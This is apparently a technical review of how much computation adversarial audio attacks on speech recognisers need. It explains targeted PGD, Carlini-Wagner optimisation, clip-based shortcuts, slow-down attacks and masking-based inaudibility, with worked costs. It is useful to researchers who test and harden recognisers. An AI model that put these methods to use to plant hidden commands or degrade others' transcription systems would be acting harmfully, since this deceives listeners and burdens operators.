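# The computing cost of adversarial audio attacks on transformer speech recognisers

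## How speech recognisers turn sound into text, and what an attack on them costs

Automatic speech recognisers are computer programs that convert recorded speech into written text. Almost all current recognisers are neural networks, and anyone who can compute how a neural network's output depends on its input can also work out a small change to the input that makes the output wrong. For speech, that change is called an adversarial perturbation, a signal added to a recording or placed before it to change the transcript. A listener still hears the original sentence, perhaps with a faint noise, but the recogniser outputs something else.

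Finding such a signal has usually meant making many small corrections in sequence, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the recogniser. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner needed about an hour per recording. Attackers want a faster process so that they can keep pace with live speech, and engineers who test or harden recognisers want one because they need perturbations for thousands of recordings. People who wish to keep private conversations out of automatic transcripts also want a faster process. Gao, Li and colleagues suggest this use for their own attack in *MORE* (2026).

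### From waveform to text

At the usual rate for speech, a one-second recording of someone saying the word "see" consists of 16,000 numbers, called samples, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI that is often targeted in attack research, first converts these samples into a spectrogram. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software cuts the sound into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and records how much energy each window has in each of 80 frequency bands. One second of sound gives about a hundred columns, or frames. The conversion is ordinary arithmetic, so a gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input raises some score fastest) can pass back through it to the individual samples.

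An encoder then turns the frames into a sequence of vectors that describe the sound more abstractly. Most current recognisers are transformers, whose encoders do this with self-attention. Self-attention recomputes each frame's vector as a mixture of all the frames in the recording, weighting each by its relevance to the frame being recomputed. The vector for the vowel in "see" can therefore carry information about the consonant before it. Because self-attention compares every frame with every other, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of frames.

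The next step depends on the type of recogniser. A CTC model (connectionist temporal classification, a method from 2006) has only a small output layer after the encoder. For each encoder frame, that layer gives a probability to every letter and to an extra symbol called the blank. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "see" as an example. Suppose the encoder produces ten frames, and the most probable symbols are s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank. Merging the repeats and then deleting the blanks gives "see". The blank between the two runs of e preserves the double letter.

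Many other frame sequences collapse to the same word, and the model's probability for a transcript $C$ given a recording $X$ adds them all up:

$$P(C \mid X)=\sum_{A}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $A$ runs over every sequence of symbols $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that collapses to $C$, and $h_t$ is the encoder's vector for frame $t$. Each factor depends on the encoder's output at one frame and on none of the other symbols, so a computer can work out all the frames at once. For the same reason, the output layer does not model spelling or grammar. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a survey by Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), notes that CTC systems often need a separate language model to be competitive.

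Whisper belongs to the other main type, the attention-based encoder-decoder. It pads the one-second recording with silence to 30 seconds, the only length its encoder accepts. The padded recording becomes 3,000 frames, which an early layer halves to 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. Only about fifty of these positions contain the word "see".

The decoder, a second stack of transformer layers, produces the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It begins from a few special tokens that carry instructions instead of text: one marks the start, one names the language, one selects transcription or translation, and another can switch off time stamps. To produce token number $i$, the decoder uses self-attention over the tokens so far and cross-attention over the encoder's output. Cross-attention gives each encoder position $t$ a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$, with the weights summing to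 one, and passes on the mixture

$$v_i=\sum_t \alpha_{t,i}\,h_t .$$

Most of the weight for "see" should fall on the fifty positions that contain speech. The decoder then gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, the software takes the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the decoder again. Beam search, a common alternative, keeps several candidate texts at once. Either way, decoding stops when the decoder produces an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length cap.

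In this process, called autoregressive decoding, each token depends on the tokens before it. One wrong token early on can cause errors in the rest of the transcript, and a misplaced end-of-text token cuts off everything after it. The same is true of a newer family of recognisers, which feed the encoder's output into a general-purpose large language model. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) lists this family alongside the other two.

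Autoregressive decoding is also slow. *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models* (Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues, 2025) cites a public leaderboard on which attention-based models got through 235 seconds of audio per second of computing, against 2,728 for a CTC model of similar size. *Whisper-Flash* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed Whisper's largest version on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The encoder took only 5–12% of the time of greedy decoding, and the decoder's loop took most of the rest. The loop is slow because the processor has to fetch all the decoder's weights from memory and launch dozens of small operations to produce each token, not because there is a lot of arithmetic. Handling several tokens in one pass therefore takes little more time than handling one, which partly determines how much computing an attack on Whisper needs.

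### Kinds of attack and how researchers score them

In this section, $x$ is the recording, $f$ is the recogniser, $y$ is the correct transcript and $\delta$ is the perturbation. Most attacks are additive, meaning that the recogniser receives $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is as long as the recording. A prefix attack adds a short sound before the speech without changing the speech itself.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen transcript. Targeted attacks are much harder because gibberish is enough for an untargeted one, as Olivier and Raj (2022) point out in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, their study of Whisper. They counted a targeted attack as a success only if Whisper transcribed the target sentence exactly.

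Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack computes gradients through the victim model, which requires the model's weights. Anyone can download Whisper's weights, for example. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, so they have to learn from repeated queries or compute gradients on a surrogate model, a different recogniser whose weights they have.

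Without a limit on $\delta$ the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could simply drown out the speech. The usual measure of loudness is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squares of all samples. At 20 dB the speech has ten times the amplitude of the perturbation, and at 40 dB a hundred times, so a higher SNR means a quieter attack. SNR averages over the whole recording, so it can stay high despite a short, loud click. Many attacks, including MORE, therefore also cap each sample of $\delta$ at a maximum size $\epsilon$. A perturbation within both limits may still be audible, because neither accounts for human hearing being much more sensitive at some frequencies than at others. SNR is an even poorer guide to audibility for a prefix, which never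 overlaps the speech.

The standard measure of an attack's damage is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "see you" and the recogniser outputs "the sea is blue", there are two substitutions and two insertions over two words, giving a WER of 200%. Olivier and Raj reached 115% on one of the small Whisper models. Gao and colleagues instead cut the attacked transcript to the length of the correct one and cap the rate at 100%, so their figures are not directly comparable with uncapped rates in other papers. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and punctuation before counting errors lowered the WER by up to 50% on several datasets, with no change in what the model had recognised. An error rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the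 same model's rate on clean speech, scored in the same way.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack on image classifiers. It needs a loss $L$, a number that is low when the model gives high probability to a certain transcript and high when it does not. With a cap $\epsilon$ on every sample, one untargeted step is

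$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Bigl(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\delta}\,L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Evaluating the formula from the inside out, the computer first runs the recogniser on $x+\delta$ and computes the loss for the correct transcript $y$. It then works backwards through the network to find, for each of the 16,000 samples, whether raising or lowering that sample would increase the loss. It moves every sample by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. Finally, the projection returns any sample of $\delta$ that has passed the limit to that limit. If the limit is 0.01 and the step is 0.001 (invented values), a sample moved in the same direction ten times in a row reaches the limit, and further moves in that direction have no effect.

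A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen transcript and changes the plus sign to a minus, so the loop makes that transcript more probable. Some attacks drop the sign function or add a penalty for loudness, but they still have to compute $\nabla_\delta L$, which takes the most computation.

An attack usually needs more than one gradient, because each gradient describes the network only close to the current input and has to be recomputed after every step. On small image datasets, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a small number of steps. Targeted speech attacks have typically taken hundreds or thousands, since they have to get a whole sequence of words right rather than a single label.

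### Teacher forcing, and why checking is slow

Teacher forcing lets an attacker compute an autoregressive model's loss without the slow loop of generating one token at a time, even though each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The attacker already knows the target text, so the software gives it to the decoder as if it were the decoder's own past output. If the target is "open the door", the decoder receives the start tokens, "open", "the" and "door" all at once. At each position it computes a probability for the next token from the correct earlier ones, with later positions masked. A single parallel pass then yields the loss for the whole sentence, and one backward pass yields the gradient.

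A low teacher-forced loss does not guarantee that the recogniser will output the target text when it runs freely. If "open" is only the second most probable first token, the decoder starts with some other word, and the high probabilities of "the" and "door" after "open" no longer matter. The attacker has to let the recogniser decode token by token to find out what it actually transcribes.

According to Gao and colleagues' analysis, teacher forcing and free decoding need the same order of arithmetic. But a teacher-forced sentence of 25 tokens takes one pass, while decoding the same sentence freely takes 25, each of which has to wait for the one before. In Zhou and colleagues' timings, the number of sequential passes determines how long each mode takes. A CTC model has no such gap, because a single pass produces both the loss used to compute the gradient and the greedy transcript.

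The one exception is that a single parallel pass can confirm a target under greedy decoding. If every target token is the most probable one at its position under teacher forcing, greedy decoding must produce exactly that target. Zhou and colleagues use the same fact to speed up transcription. A small network predicts eight tokens ahead and Whisper checks them in one pass, which makes transcription of clean read speech about three times as fast with identical output. The single-pass check does not work for beam search, which Olivier and Raj left on in their attacks. It also cannot measure the WER of an untargeted attack, because the wrong transcript is not known in advance.

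### The cost account

For an attack computed separately for each recording, the bill comes to roughly

$$\text{per-use cost}\;\approx\;K\times M\times(\text{forward pass}+\text{backward pass})\;+\;\text{checks for success}.$$

$K$ is the number of gradient steps, and $M$ is the number of simulated conditions per step. $M$ is one if the attacker feeds the file directly into the recogniser. It is larger if the perturbation has to still work after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, because the attacker averages the gradient over several simulated echoes, filters and background noises. $M$ can also be larger against a defence that adds random noise to its input, such as randomised smoothing.

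In an attack, the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, or slightly more. In training, each matrix multiplication needs two more of the same size in the backward pass, one for the gradient of its input and one for the gradient of its weights. An attack doesn't change the weights, so it needs only the input gradient. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) counts the same saving for the frozen part of a language model. The attention products are an exception because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the audio, so each still needs two multiplications in the backward pass. With 1,500 positions, these products add about a fifth to the other arithmetic in the encoder of Whisper's largest version and about two thirds in its smallest. A forward and backward pass together therefore take between 2.2 and 2.4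 times the computation of a forward pass alone. Gao and colleagues use a multiplier of 2 to 3, which is consistent with this range.

Each step of the attack changes the audio, so the encoder has to run again in full. Whisper pads short recordings to thirty seconds, so its encoder does as much computation for one second of speech as for thirty. The decoder has the same width and number of layers, but under teacher forcing it processes only a couple of dozen tokens, compared with the encoder's 1,500 positions. The encoder therefore does most of the arithmetic in a gradient step, although the decoder takes most of the time in everyday transcription.

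Some attacks do the expensive work in advance. The attacker may compute one universal perturbation that works on any recording, or train a perturbation generator, a network that outputs a fresh perturbation in a single forward pass. If the preparation costs $T$ and the result serves $N$ recordings, the average is

$$\text{cost per recording}\;\approx\;\frac{T}{N}+\text{whatever remains to be done on each one}.$$

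Once a universal perturbation has been computed, using it takes almost no further computation, because the attacker only adds or plays a stored sound. A trained generator needs one pass through its network, which may be much smaller than the recogniser under attack.

The following figures are invented round numbers. They assume a forward pass of 20 milliseconds, a backward pass of 30 milliseconds, a full decoding run of half a second, and $K=1{,}000$ steps.

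| Attack (invented figures) | Gradient steps | Checks | Total per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition, check every tenth step | 50 s | 50 s | 100 s |
| One condition, check every step | 50 s | 500 s | 550 s |
| Ten conditions, check every tenth step | 500 s | 50 s | 550 s |
| Precomputed for 100,000 s, used 100 times | – | – | 1,000 s |
| Precomputed for 100,000 s, used 1,000 times | – | – | 100 s |
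| Precomputed for 100,000 s, used a million times | – | – | 0.1 s |

Checking for success at every step multiplies the first attack's computation by more than five and does not improve the gradients. Olivier and Raj did check at every step in their targeted attack, so that they could tighten the loudness limit after each success and continue. The precomputed attack takes as much computation as the most efficient of the others at a thousand uses, and far less at a million.

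The table does not show how well each attack works. A perturbation that has to work on every recording cannot be tailored to any one of them, and in Olivier and Raj's study the universal perturbation did less damage than those made for individual recordings. A fair comparison of the computation two attacks need would use the same target recogniser, aim, perturbation loudness and success rate, but published experiments rarely hold all four fixed. Running time also depends on the processor, so counts of steps and passes are easier to compare across papers.

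### Efficient attacks and attacks on efficiency

The literature uses "efficiency" in two unrelated senses. An efficient attack needs little computation from the attacker. A slow-down attack reduces the recogniser's efficiency by making it do more computation, at the operator's expense, and may itself be slow to compute.

Slow-down attacks exploit the end-of-text token. A CTC model does a fixed amount of work for a given length of audio, but an autoregressive decoder keeps going until that token appears. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) used 100 gradient steps per recording to make the token less probable. On Speech2Text, an encoder-decoder from Meta, the transcript of every attacked recording from the LibriSpeech audiobook corpus reached the cap of 1,001 tokens, and the average delay rose fortyfold, from 218 milliseconds to about 8,700. Whisper's average delay rose by only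 about 60–70%.

MORE went further on Whisper, raising the output of its largest version on LibriSpeech from 22 tokens per recording to 301. The attack's first steps push the transcript away from the correct words. Later steps train the perturbation towards a text that repeats itself, and the method doubles that text at intervals. Gao and colleagues put the increase in the victim's computation at 10 to 14 times, but this overstates the increase in arithmetic operations. Their baseline for the largest model, 68 billion operations, is exactly two operations per parameter for each of 22 tokens. It therefore leaves out the encoder, which takes around two trillion operations to process 1,500 positions, with or without the attack. Their measurements of decoding time are better evidence of harm. On the same model, decoding time rose almost in proportion to the length of the output.

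MORE takes a lot of computation by the account above. Each doubling of the target lengthens the teacher-forced pass in every later step. To build the next target, the attacker also has to run the victim model until it has decoded the current one in full, which takes longer the better the attack is working.

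## The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech and attempts to shorten it

Before 2018, the best targeted attack on a neural speech recogniser could only produce phrases that sounded like what the speaker had said. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) removed that restriction. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a CTC model built around a recurrent network, which reads the frames in order and carries a memory from each frame to the next. The model produces 50 output frames per second. Transformers have since overtaken such recognisers, but later attacks, including the one adapted for Whisper, still follow Carlini and Wagner's procedure. Their attack is white-box and feeds the altered file directly into the recogniser, and the 2018 recordings no longer worked when played through a loudspeaker.

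### The objective and the falling loudness limit

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the transcript exactly equal to a target $t$. Gradient descent cannot work with that condition directly, because a transcript either matches or it doesn't, and a near miss gives no gradient to follow. They used the CTC loss instead, which is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the target:

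$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau .$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second makes the target more probable. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between them. The quantity $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the recording, so unlike SNR it measures peaks. It is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the speech.

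The limit $\tau$ starts high, so that a working perturbation is easy to find. Once the recogniser outputs the target, the attacker lowers $\tau$ and continues from the current perturbation, repeating this until no solution turns up under the new limit. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess how quiet the perturbation can be for a given recording and target. Carlini and Wagner ran up to 5,000 steps with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each sample.

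The 2018 experiment used the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, with ten wrong transcripts chosen at random for each. All 1,000 attacks produced the chosen transcript exactly. The mean distortion was −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about a thirty-fifth of the speech's, and 95% of results fell between −15 and −45 dB. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB. Making DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as speech took 20,000 steps and a louder perturbation, at −20 dB on average. Making it output nothing was easier and needed less than −45 dB.

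A second stage made the perturbations quieter still. If the target is "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX", the CTC loss keeps pushing the A to be more like an A, although only the X needs to change. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss that ignores every frame that is already right:

$$\ell_i=\max\Bigl(\max_{s\ne\pi_i} f_i(s)-f_i(\pi_i),\;0\Bigr)$$

Here $f_i(s)$ is the model's score for symbol $s$ at frame $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the target symbol for that frame. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward the wrong symbol.) The loss for a frame falls to zero as soon as the target symbol has the highest score. Each frame has its own constant $c_i$, so one symbol that is hard to produce no longer raises the weight on all the others.

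This loss requires an alignment, which is a choice of symbol for each frame. A phrase has far too many possible alignments to try them all, so Carlini and Wagner took one from the successful first-stage perturbation and kept it fixed. The mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 dB, cutting its amplitude by more than half. But the result was only guaranteed to work against greedy decoding. Under beam search, the transcripts were often close to the target but did not match it.

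### Where the hour goes

One example took about an hour on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. If that hour covers the full 5,000 steps, each step took

$$\frac{3{,}600\ \text{s}}{5{,}000}=0.72\ \text{s}.$$

At 0.72 seconds per step, the 20,000 steps for a music clip would take four hours. Carlini and Wagner could also attack ten recordings at once, which cut the time to a few minutes each. If a batch of ten also took about an hour, each example took six minutes, or 0.07 seconds per step, so an attack on a single recording must have left most of the card idle. Each recording in a batch still needed a final round of fine-tuning on its own. In their talk slides, Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the difficulty of handling recordings of different lengths. They also link the one-hour figure to very long recordings, so 0.72 seconds per step is probably too high for a typical one.

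Only a small part of the 5,000 steps seems necessary for success. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) ran a similar gradient attack on DeepSpeech and tracked the share of recordings that had reached their targets after each iteration. All had done so by iteration 94, less than 2% of Carlini and Wagner's allowance. The targets were short, averaging fewer than five words against about twelve in the original recordings, and the success curve does not show how loud the perturbations were by then. Still, the result suggests that most of the hour went into making working perturbations quieter.

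Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, separately recorded the first successful step and the step with the best result. They published only the differences between English and German, not the average step numbers, but their success rates fit the same pattern. Within 1,000 steps, every attack succeeded when the target was about as long as the original transcript, and 39 of 40 succeeded in each language when it was about one and a half times as long. The English failure was an attempt to turn the two words "Poor Alice" into an eight-word command.

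The attack also spends its steps unevenly before it first succeeds. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019) found in *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* that correcting the last three wrong characters took 55% of the generation time, and the last one alone took 32%. By that stage most of the audio needs no further change. They therefore compared the current transcript with the target, used CTC's frame-by-frame symbols to find the stretch of audio behind each wrong character, and multiplied the perturbation there by 1.2. Once the attack had succeeded, they reduced the step size at intervals.

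The attack by Liu and Wan's group took 251 seconds per example on the same model of card and the same 100 recordings. It always succeeded, and its perturbations were about 9 dB quieter than Carlini and Wagner's. It is unclear how much of this fourteenfold speedup comes from the weighting. The group allowed 500 steps instead of 5,000, which by itself could account for a factor of ten, and they compared their time with the published time of one hour instead of also running the older attack for 500 steps. The time per step was similar, at 0.50 seconds for the newer attack and 0.72 for the older one.

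A more drastic way to save steps is not to lower the limit at all. Zhang, Yan and colleagues took this approach in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (2020). They capped each sample of the perturbation at a fixed fraction of the original sample at the same instant, so silent passages stay almost silent. The attack took minutes instead of hours on Wav2letter+, a convolutional CTC model. However, the attacker has to choose the fraction beforehand, and the attack stops at its first success without looking for a quieter solution.

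SirenAttack shows why iteration counts can mislead. Du and colleagues first search for a rough perturbation without gradients, moving a swarm of 25 random candidates towards the best ones found so far, and then finish with gradient steps. They call the method more efficient because it reached full success at iteration 79, compared with 94 for the plain gradient attack. But a single run of the swarm search can take up to 30 rounds, or 750 forward passes. The average SirenAttack example took 1,560 seconds on a 1080 Ti, whereas 94 gradient steps at 0.72 seconds each would take about 68 seconds.

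### Attacking only the opening of a recording

*FAAG* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps Carlini and Wagner's optimisation but runs it on shorter audio. The method, Fast Adversarial Audio Generation, cuts out the opening of a recording, attacks only that clip, and then rejoins it to the untouched remainder. Each gradient step takes less computation because the recogniser processes only the clip. Perturbing fewer samples would not have this effect if the whole recording still went through the model.

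To choose the length of the clip, the attacker first transcribes the original recording and works out how many output frames the model used per character. The clip then gets enough frames for the target at the same rate:

$$n=\frac{|c|}{|y|}\times|t|\times s$$

Here $n$ is the clip's length in samples, $|c|$ is the number of output frames for the whole recording, $s$ is the number of samples per frame, and $|y|$ and $|t|$ are the numbers of characters in the recording's transcript and in the target. Since $|c|\times s$ is the length of the recording in samples, the formula multiplies that length by $|t|/|y|$. As an invented example, suppose a four-second recording gives 200 frames and a transcript of 40 characters, or five frames per character. A target of 17 characters then needs 85 frames, or 1.7 seconds.

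The target also needs a separator at the end, because the speech that follows can corrupt its last word. With a single space, DeepSpeech got 81% of the target's characters right on average. Adding the word "and" raised this to 90%, and two spaces to 95%. Miao and colleagues also tried making the clip longer than the formula requires, but found no rule for how much extra length helps.

They allowed 1,000 steps. After every hundredth step, they multiplied the loudness limit by 0.8 if the attack was succeeding. Multiplying amplitude by 0.8 lowers it by 1.9 dB, so 1,000 steps allow at most ten reductions, or about 19 dB in all. A short run therefore restricts how quiet the perturbation can become, even when the attack succeeds early.

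For one recording and the target "call john smith", the time on a Titan Xp graphics card fell from 6:03 to 2:25 minutes, a saving of 60%. Each of these times appears to cover ten examples. Miao and colleagues' introduction gives about two minutes for ten examples on one GPU, and their runs on 100 recordings work out at 42 seconds per example for the older attack. A single example therefore took about 36 seconds with the older attack and 15 with FAAG. The runs on 100 recordings from TIMIT, a corpus of short read sentences, show how the saving depends on the target:

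| Target phrase | Share of recording attacked | Whole recording, per example | FAAG, per example | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "call john" | 30% | 42 s | 11 s | 75% |
| "call john smith" | 46% | 42 s | 16 s | 63% |
| "call john smith and david" | 70% | 43 s | 25 s | 43% |

The 60% figure in the paper's abstract is therefore typical of a short command in a much longer sentence. The shortcut would save no time if the target were as long as the original transcript. Miao and colleagues also applied it to a more demanding attack, designed to work when played aloud in a room, where it cut the time from 30 minutes to 21.

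FAAG's success rate of over 85% is the average share of the target's characters that came out right, not the share of attacks that succeeded, so 91% for "call john smith" means a little more than one wrong character per attempt. Carlini and Wagner would have counted many of those attempts as failures. Their attack scored only 89% on the same measure when Miao and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps, but it succeeded almost every time when Markert and colleagues ran it for the same number of steps on the same version of DeepSpeech. FAAG's small lead in accuracy may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline.

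FAAG also has an easier task. It only has to place the target at the start of a transcript that continues with the original words, while Carlini and Wagner replaced the whole transcript. The perturbation is louder as well, by 3 to 7 dB in the runs on 100 recordings, where 6 dB is a doubling of amplitude. (These loudness figures are not comparable with Carlini and Wagner's, because the formula Miao and colleagues print for them could not produce values of that size.)

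Success also depends on the attack's position in the recording. The success rate stayed below 25% at the end, and the attack did not work at all in the middle. Miao and colleagues suspect this is because the recogniser's language model lets earlier words influence later ones. Defenders can use the same weakness as a simple countermeasure. When Miao and colleagues played an ordinary recording before the adversarial one, the target phrase disappeared from the transcript with both FAAG and the older attack.

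### One gradient step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs the least computation of any gradient attack. It computes one gradient and moves every sample by the full amount the limit allows, which is equivalent to PGD with one large step. Carlini and Wagner found that it does not work for targeted attacks on DeepSpeech. The CTC loss at first falls faster along the FGSM direction than along a straight line towards a known solution, but it soon levels off well above the value at which the model outputs the target phrase. One step can be enough for an untargeted attack.

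Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, measured what PGD's additional steps gain over FGSM's single step. They wanted to make audio CAPTCHAs (listening tests that websites use to keep out automated programs) that people could solve but speech recognisers could not. They used both methods to attack DeepSpeech on 500 LibriSpeech recordings, capping the change to each sample at between 250 and 400 on a scale that runs to 32,768. At the tightest cap, FGSM produced a WER of 56% and PGD 112%. Even at the loosest cap, FGSM reached only 68%. PGD's changes were also slightly quieter at every cap, with an SNR of 17.5 dB against FGSM's 17.0 at the tightest and 14.1 against 12.9 at the loosest. The PGD figures are averages over 81 settings of between 20 and 100 steps.

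The two methods differed much less on the other measure, the share of recordings transcribed with at least one error. This was 95–98% under FGSM and 100% under PGD. The measure does little to distinguish a strong attack from a weak one, because DeepSpeech made at least one error in 34% of the same recordings without any attack.

An untargeted attack takes little computing time, even with 50 steps. Hossen and Hei generated 500 recordings in 3.67 minutes on a server with four graphics cards, or 0.44 seconds each. The times per step below are the published times divided by the number of steps allowed.

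| Attack on DeepSpeech | Steps allowed | Time per example | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, one at a time | 5,000 | 3,600 s | 0.72 s |
| Carlini and Wagner, batch of ten (if the batch takes an hour) | 5,000 | 360 s | 0.07 s |
| Liu and colleagues, weighted attack | 500 | 251 s | 0.50 s |
| Miao and colleagues, whole recording | 1,000 | 42 s | 0.04 s |
| Miao and colleagues, FAAG, "call john smith" | 1,000 | 16 s | 0.02 s |
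| Hossen and Hei, untargeted PGD | 50 | 0.44 s | 0.01 s |

The time per step varies about eightyfold, although every row concerns some version of DeepSpeech. Differences in batching, hardware and recording length probably explain most of this variation. The published time of one hour is therefore a poor baseline for a new method. When Miao and colleagues ran the older attack, it took 42 seconds per example, mainly because they used a fifth of the steps and each step ran about seventeen times faster.

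Extra steps can make an attack on an attention-based model weaker. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) compared single-step FGSM with seven-step PGD on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, capping the change to each audio sample at 0.01. On DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model, the WER was 78% under FGSM and 98% under PGD. On a transformer encoder-decoder, it was 65% under FGSM and 23% under PGD.

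Label smoothing, a training method that teaches a model to leave a little probability for wrong answers, is part of the explanation. When the researchers retrained the transformer without it, the order reversed, to 22% for FGSM and 59% for PGD. Their attacks also stepped towards a random sentence instead of away from the correct one, and seven steps were too few to reach any target. Hossen and Hei's large advantage for PGD comes from a CTC model, and an attacker cannot assume the same advantage elsewhere, though this result does not show that PGD fails on attention decoders in general.

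### Which savings depend on CTC

Lowering the limit also works against attention decoders. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 5,000 steps on several architectures. On a transformer encoder-decoder, it succeeded on all 100 recordings at an average SNR of 37 dB. When they removed the decoder and read the same encoder's output with CTC, the attack again always succeeded, at 40 dB, so the perturbation was only slightly louder with the attention decoder.

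Recurrent models were harder to attack in that study. The attack succeeded on 91% of recordings against the CTC version and 66% against the encoder-decoder, with much louder perturbations. Olivier and Raj did not report how many steps each model needed before the first success, so it is unknown how much computation stopping early would save on an attention decoder. Żelasko and colleagues' longer targeted attack, which adds a hearing-based limit, also worked on both of their models, but they started the attack on the transformer with a loudness limit 75 times higher.

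None of these studies tested the other shortcuts on an attention decoder, so their effect there has to be inferred from how the models work. Miao and colleagues warn that FAAG's formula does not apply to Kaldi, an older type of recogniser with no CTC output. The formula should still give a clip length for a transformer, since it needs only the length of the recording and the two character counts. FAAG depends more on the clip producing nearly the same text alone as it does with the rest of the recording attached. A transformer's self-attention mixes later speech into the encoder's vectors for the opening, and the decoder can attend to any part of the recording, so a perturbation computed on the clip alone may fail once the attacker joins the rest back on.

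Shortening the clip would also save almost no computation on Whisper, because padding makes its encoder do the same amount of work however short the clip is. It would still save computation on an attention-based recogniser that accepts shorter inputs. Batching might be simpler on Whisper than on DeepSpeech, because Whisper's inputs all have the same length, which would avoid the problem that forced Carlini and Wagner to fine-tune each recording separately. However, the gain could be smaller, since a transformer encoder processes all its frames in parallel and may already keep the graphics card busy with a single recording.

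Liu and Wan's weighting requires locating the stretch of audio that produced each wrong character. CTC gives this location directly, while an attention decoder gives only cross-attention weights, which can be spread over many positions. Carlini and Wagner's second stage also uses CTC's frames, but its main idea might be easier to apply to an attention decoder than to the model they designed it for. Under teacher forcing, each target token has exactly one position in the output, so the attacker would not need to find an alignment. The loss could ignore every token that is already the most probable at its position, and once the loss was zero for every token, greedy decoding would produce the target.

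## The 2019 attack on Lingvo: the added computation for inaudibility and room echo

Listeners could often hear the perturbation in Carlini and Wagner's recordings, and it stopped working once the sound had travelled through a room. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tried to fix both problems in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They attacked Google's Lingvo, which was among the best recognisers of its time. Lingvo is an attention-based encoder-decoder like Whisper, but it uses recurrent networks instead of transformers. It has no CTC output, so the attack minimises Lingvo's training loss, cross-entropy, which is the sum of the target tokens' negative log probabilities.

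Recurrence affects how long each gradient step takes. As Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) explain in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, an attacker has to unroll a recurrent model, which means passing the gradient back through all its time steps, and the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The time steps also have to run one after another, while a transformer encoder processes all its frames at once. Step counts from Lingvo are therefore a better guide to Whisper than running times, which Qin and colleagues did not publish.

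### Hiding the perturbation under the speech

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 compression relies on it to discard sound that nobody would hear. Qin and colleagues used it to find where in a recording they could add sound without a listener noticing.

They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and looked for peaks in each window's spectrum. Each peak raises the hearing threshold around its own frequency, and the effect falls off on either side. Adding these effects to the threshold of hearing in silence gives the masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$, the level below which a listener should not hear an added sound in frequency band $k$. The attack then penalises any part of the perturbation above that level:

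$$\ell_\theta=\frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\max\bigl\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\bigr\}$$

Here $N$ is the window length and $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level in band $k$, in decibels. As an invented example, suppose the threshold in one band is 40 dB. A perturbation at 46 dB adds 6 to the sum, while one at 30 dB adds nothing. A penalty of this shape, zero up to a limit and rising beyond it, is called a hinge loss. It lets the attack use all the masked space freely. (In the actual computation, Qin and colleagues left out the logarithms to keep the gradients stable.)

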